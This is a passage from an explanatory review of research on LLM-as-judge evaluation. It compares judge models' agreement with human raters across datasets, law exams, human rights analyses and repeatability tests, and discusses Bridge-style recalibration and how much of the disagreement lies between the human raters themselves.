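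### One set of judges on 20 datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of tasks. The researchers had 11 models rate more than 70,000 human-rated items from 20 datasets. Where possible, they prompted the models with the original instructions to the human raters, plus a request to answer without explanation. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for scores. They replaced refusals and unusable replies with a random choice from the allowed answers.

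The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o. The last column gives the average agreement between one person and the raters' combined verdict, where the researchers could estimate it.

| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response follows an instruction (LLMBar, ordinary pairs) | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Steps in solving mathematics problems | Correlation | 0.82 | – |
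| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English–German translations, 2023 | Correlation | 0.22 | – |
| Chatbot replies (Persona Chat, labels) | Kappa | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot replies (Topical Chat, labels) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of medical answers | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

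On average, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, the best of the models that reliably gave usable replies. On SummEval's summaries, however, Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o.

The task alone is a poor predictor of how well a judge will agree with people. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English–German translation was almost three times as high on the 2020 data as on the 2023 data, and the other five models in the paper's main table also did worse on the newer set. Translation systems improved in between, so the newer set may have had fewer bad translations to pick out, but the raters and guidelines may also have changed.

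Agreement also depended on the quality being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had the highest correlations with human ratings on verbosity and on whether a text was acceptable, while the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. Every model agreed poorly with people about how engaging a text was. Since GPT-4o was one of the better judges of verbosity when asked about it directly, it may well have been able to detect that the Java summary was too long.

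Agreement with human raters was among the worst on safety and toxicity tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to models' safety training, which led to many refusals. But the refusals were replaced with random answers, which would pull kappa towards zero, not below it. All six models in the main table had a negative kappa on DICES-990, so the answers they did give must have tended to contradict the human ratings.

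All the models had higher correlations with non-expert raters than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards. They call this speculative, and the comparison is weak because the two kinds of rater mostly judged different datasets. On the one set of 350 conversations that both rated, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd workers. Expertise made almost no difference there, but agreement was too poor for this to be strong evidence.

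The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. That comparison has the same weakness and it matters more in practice because most LLM judges grade the output of other models.

### Recent judges, from jokes to law exams

These differences between tasks persist with newer judges. For a user study, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used GPT-5 to score work that 162 people had produced with a chatbot. To check the judge, three people rated 54 submissions from each task. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the average human rating was 0.575 for images meant to reproduce a target picture, but only 0.171 for messages applying for a sales job and 0.156 for funny acronyms. GPT-5 could compare an image with its target, but the prompt contained no information about what these three people would find funny.

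Two studies of legal reasoning reached opposite conclusions about LLM judges. In the more favourable one, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded answers to German law exams. The judge received the task, a reference solution and a ten-part rubric worth 100 points. Three reviewers also graded each of 45 solutions to 15 tasks without knowing who or what had written it.

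The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by 10.8 points on average. The highest and lowest of the three human grades were typically 23.9 points apart. By a rough calculation, a fourth reviewer would differ from the average by about 13 points, so the judge came at least as close to it as another person would.

The judge did less well on solutions written by language models, where the correlation was 0.64. In the alternative annotator test, it beat three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, which was enough to pass. On solutions written by models, neither it nor the five other judges in the study beat any of the reviewers. The 20 datasets show the same pattern, but here people and models were given the same exam tasks. Only 15 solutions came from models, so the drop in correlation could be due to chance. The pass is also uncertain,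 because with five reviewers the judge's true winning rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared the analyses with the court's own reasoning. They noted whether each analysis included each of four legal steps, such as checking whether a restriction had a basis in law, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully it dealt with each step. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 assessed the analyses in the same way.

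The judges agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but their scores for how well the analysis handled the step had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The students found the most serious weaknesses in the final step, assessing whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society. The judges gave their lowest scores to a different step for two of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4.

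The range of answer quality probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The German solutions came from unaided participants, people working with AI, and both strong and weak models. One strong model wrote all the human rights analyses, and most received a 4 or a 5. A half-point error hardly affects the order of answers that range from 1 to 5, but it can reverse the order of two answers that both deserve about 4.5. Access to a reference doesn't explain the difference, because the judges in both studies had an expert solution to compare with.

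### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A judge can rank systems correctly but still often misrank their individual answers. In Song and colleagues' comparison, three judges ranked 32 models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of about 0.99. On the individual answers of a single model, the average Pearson correlation between two judges was 0.72. The intraclass correlation, which also falls when one judge scores more harshly than another, was 0.67.

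Averaging can explain this. Suppose a judge's score for one answer is typically off by 1.5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If answer A deserves one point more than answer B, the judge will put them in the right order about 68% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the error in a system's average shrinks to 0.15 points. A system whose answers deserve one point more on average will then score higher practically every time, and one whose answers deserve only 0.2 points more will score higher 83% of the time.

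The ranking was also stable partly because the 32 models differed so much in quality. Their average scores ranged from 1.2, for a small model without instruction training, to 7.8, for DeepSeek-R1. A ranking of ten systems of similar quality would be less stable. The judges agreed less about the best models' answers, and the intraclass correlation for DeepSeek-R1's answers was only 0.38.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a system's answers. If a judge overrates step-by-step summaries and one system always writes them, that system will rank too high however many tasks the test includes. Song's group describes such an error in the scoring of a pitch for an online tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising the confident projections and professional tone. All three judges missed that a government policy had banned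 this kind of business in 2021.

The researchers then had the judges write down relevant knowledge, possible biases and a rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave a 3.7, but Gemini still gave a 9.9. Across the tests, this lowered agreement between judges by 21% to 34%. Song's group takes this as evidence that the earlier consensus was largely superficial. But judges that write their own rubrics may disagree because they are grading different things, so the tutoring example is more convincing than the average drop.

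The human rights study, which did have human ratings, shows a similar gap. All three judges ranked the three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order as the students did, but they agreed only weakly with the students about individual analyses. The matching order isn't strong evidence, since a random order of three prompts would match one time in six. A judge chosen for how it ranks systems still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to select single answers or provide rewards in training.

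### Repeatable but wrong

Checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts requires no human labels, but it can miss serious errors. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges several times on the same MT-Bench pairs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges, choosing the answer in one position 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.289, the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability, at 0.988, and a milder position bias, choosing the answer in one position 62.5% of the time. High repeatability was to be expected because the researchers ran every judge at a temperature of 0.

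*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same with pointwise scores. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people and two local judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored each answer from 0 to 100. Llama gave an answer exactly the same score three times in a row in 97.3% of cases, and Qwen did so in 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, so the more repeatable judge agreed with people less.

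Both judges also did much better on some kinds of question than on others.

| Kind of question | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.592 | 0.678 |
| Instruction following | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Writing | 0.156 | 0.132 |

Each correlation covers 60 answers, so small differences mean little. The gap in mathematics is large enough to be real and suggests that Llama often couldn't tell whether an answer was right. Repeating the judgment would not have revealed this.

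### Differences that a few human labels can correct

Llama's scores in that study were 23 points too high on average. If a judge differs from people in such a regular way, a small set of human labels is enough to estimate the difference and remove it. Maia Polo and colleagues built a statistical model for this, called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has an underlying human score, z_human, and that the judge's underlying score is a distorted version of it:

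z_judge = β × z_human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

β stretches or shrinks the scale. The x terms are features of the answer, such as its length, and each γ measures how much the judge favours that feature compared with people. The chance that people give a rating of k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(αₖ − z_human))

where αₖ is the cutoff for that rating. The judge has cutoffs of its own, so it can be harsher or more lenient than people. The method has four steps:

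1. Get the judge's probability for every possible rating, either directly or by sampling many replies.
2. Convert these probabilities into one underlying score for each answer.
3. Use the answers with human labels to estimate β, the γ values and the human cutoffs.
4. Apply the estimates to new answers to predict how people would rate them.

Suppose there are only two ratings, "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and the judge gives an answer an 88% chance of being acceptable. Its underlying score is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. If the human labels show that β is 2 and the human cutoff is 1, the underlying human score is 2 / 2 = 1. The corrected chance that people would accept the answer is then 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 1)), or 50%, so the judge's 88% was far too confident.

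The researchers tested Bridge on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena with 20 to 320 human labels for training and no features. Averaged over the six judges, the corrected ratings matched the human ratings more often than the raw ones did, and their probabilities were closer to how often people gave each rating. The main results appear as curves without exact figures. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw ratings, and Bridge was clearly better than this simpler method only on BiGGen Bench. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recalibrating at all rather than from Bridge's particular formula.

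Without features, Bridge can't improve a judge's ranking of answers. If β is positive, an answer with a higher underlying judge score still scores higher after the correction. Subtracting 23 points from all of Llama's scores wouldn't change its ranking either.

Features can change the order. Across the six judges, longer answers got lower scores than people's ratings implied. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creativity and overvalued bold text. In the example above, suppose an answer is one standard deviation longer than average and γ for length is −0.5. The underlying human score becomes (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, and the chance of acceptance rises from 50% to 56%.

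Maia Polo's group describes these γ values as associations, not causes, so they don't prove that length itself affects the judge. If a judge's scores are noisy and people tend to prefer longer answers because those answers are better, length will help predict the human ratings even when it has no effect on the judge's scores. The formula would then make it look as if the judge undervalues length.

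A correction learned on one task may also be wrong for another. The Chatbot Arena estimates would raise the predicted score of a long answer, which would worsen the error on the Java summary. Learning that length should lower the score of a code summary would require labels from the code summaries.

### How much of the disagreement is between people?

Morabito and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low correlations with human ratings on job messages and acronyms mainly to disagreement among the human raters. They treat agreement between people as the practical upper limit on a judge's agreement with them.

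As in the programming study, the comparison isn't quite fair to the human raters, because it compares people with each other but the judge with an average, here of three people. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the ratings of a fourth person like them would correlate with that average at r / √((1 + 2r) / 3).

| Task | Two people | Expected for a fourth person | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
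| Target images | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than a person would on the images but only about half as well as a person on the other two tasks, so the raters' disagreement doesn't fully account for its low correlations there. But with 54 submissions, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.4, so the judge could still be as good as a person. A judge could also score higher than the fourth person, since one that predicted the group's shared taste perfectly would reach about 0.68 on the acronyms.

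The same calculation makes the judges in the human rights study look much better. The law students agreed very little on how fully each step was handled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09. Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all the ratings were high, which leaves little variation to agree on, and note that 87% of the students' ratings were within a point of each other. But the lack of variation also limits how well a judge can correlate with the students. If two students correlated at 0.09, a fourth student would reach only about 0.14, and all three judges did better than that. The true correlation between students may be higher, because alpha also falls when some students rate more harshly than others. Even so, the data don't support the paper's conclusion that the judges are consistent without being valid.

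Disagreement between people can also hide improvements in a judge. In tests by Norman's group, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 with GPT-4o to 0.606 with GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, it only rose from 0.451 to 0.457. People agree so little on MT-Bench that a better judge has little room to score higher.

Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between these kappas and the judges' raw agreement on MT-Bench, which was about 80% to 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but if a judge and a human rater have a one-in-three chance of matching, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw percentages leave out and kappa apparently includes.

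LLM judges also failed on tasks where people agreed with each other. In Tiwari's study, the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for ratings of free text, perhaps because such a small model gave many plainly wrong answers. Both judges' correlations were far lower. On Persona Chat's labels, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.24, while one person typically reached 0.88. The two people who rated the code summaries also agreed with each other far more than any LLM judge agreed with them, so differences in taste can't explain the judges' poor results there.
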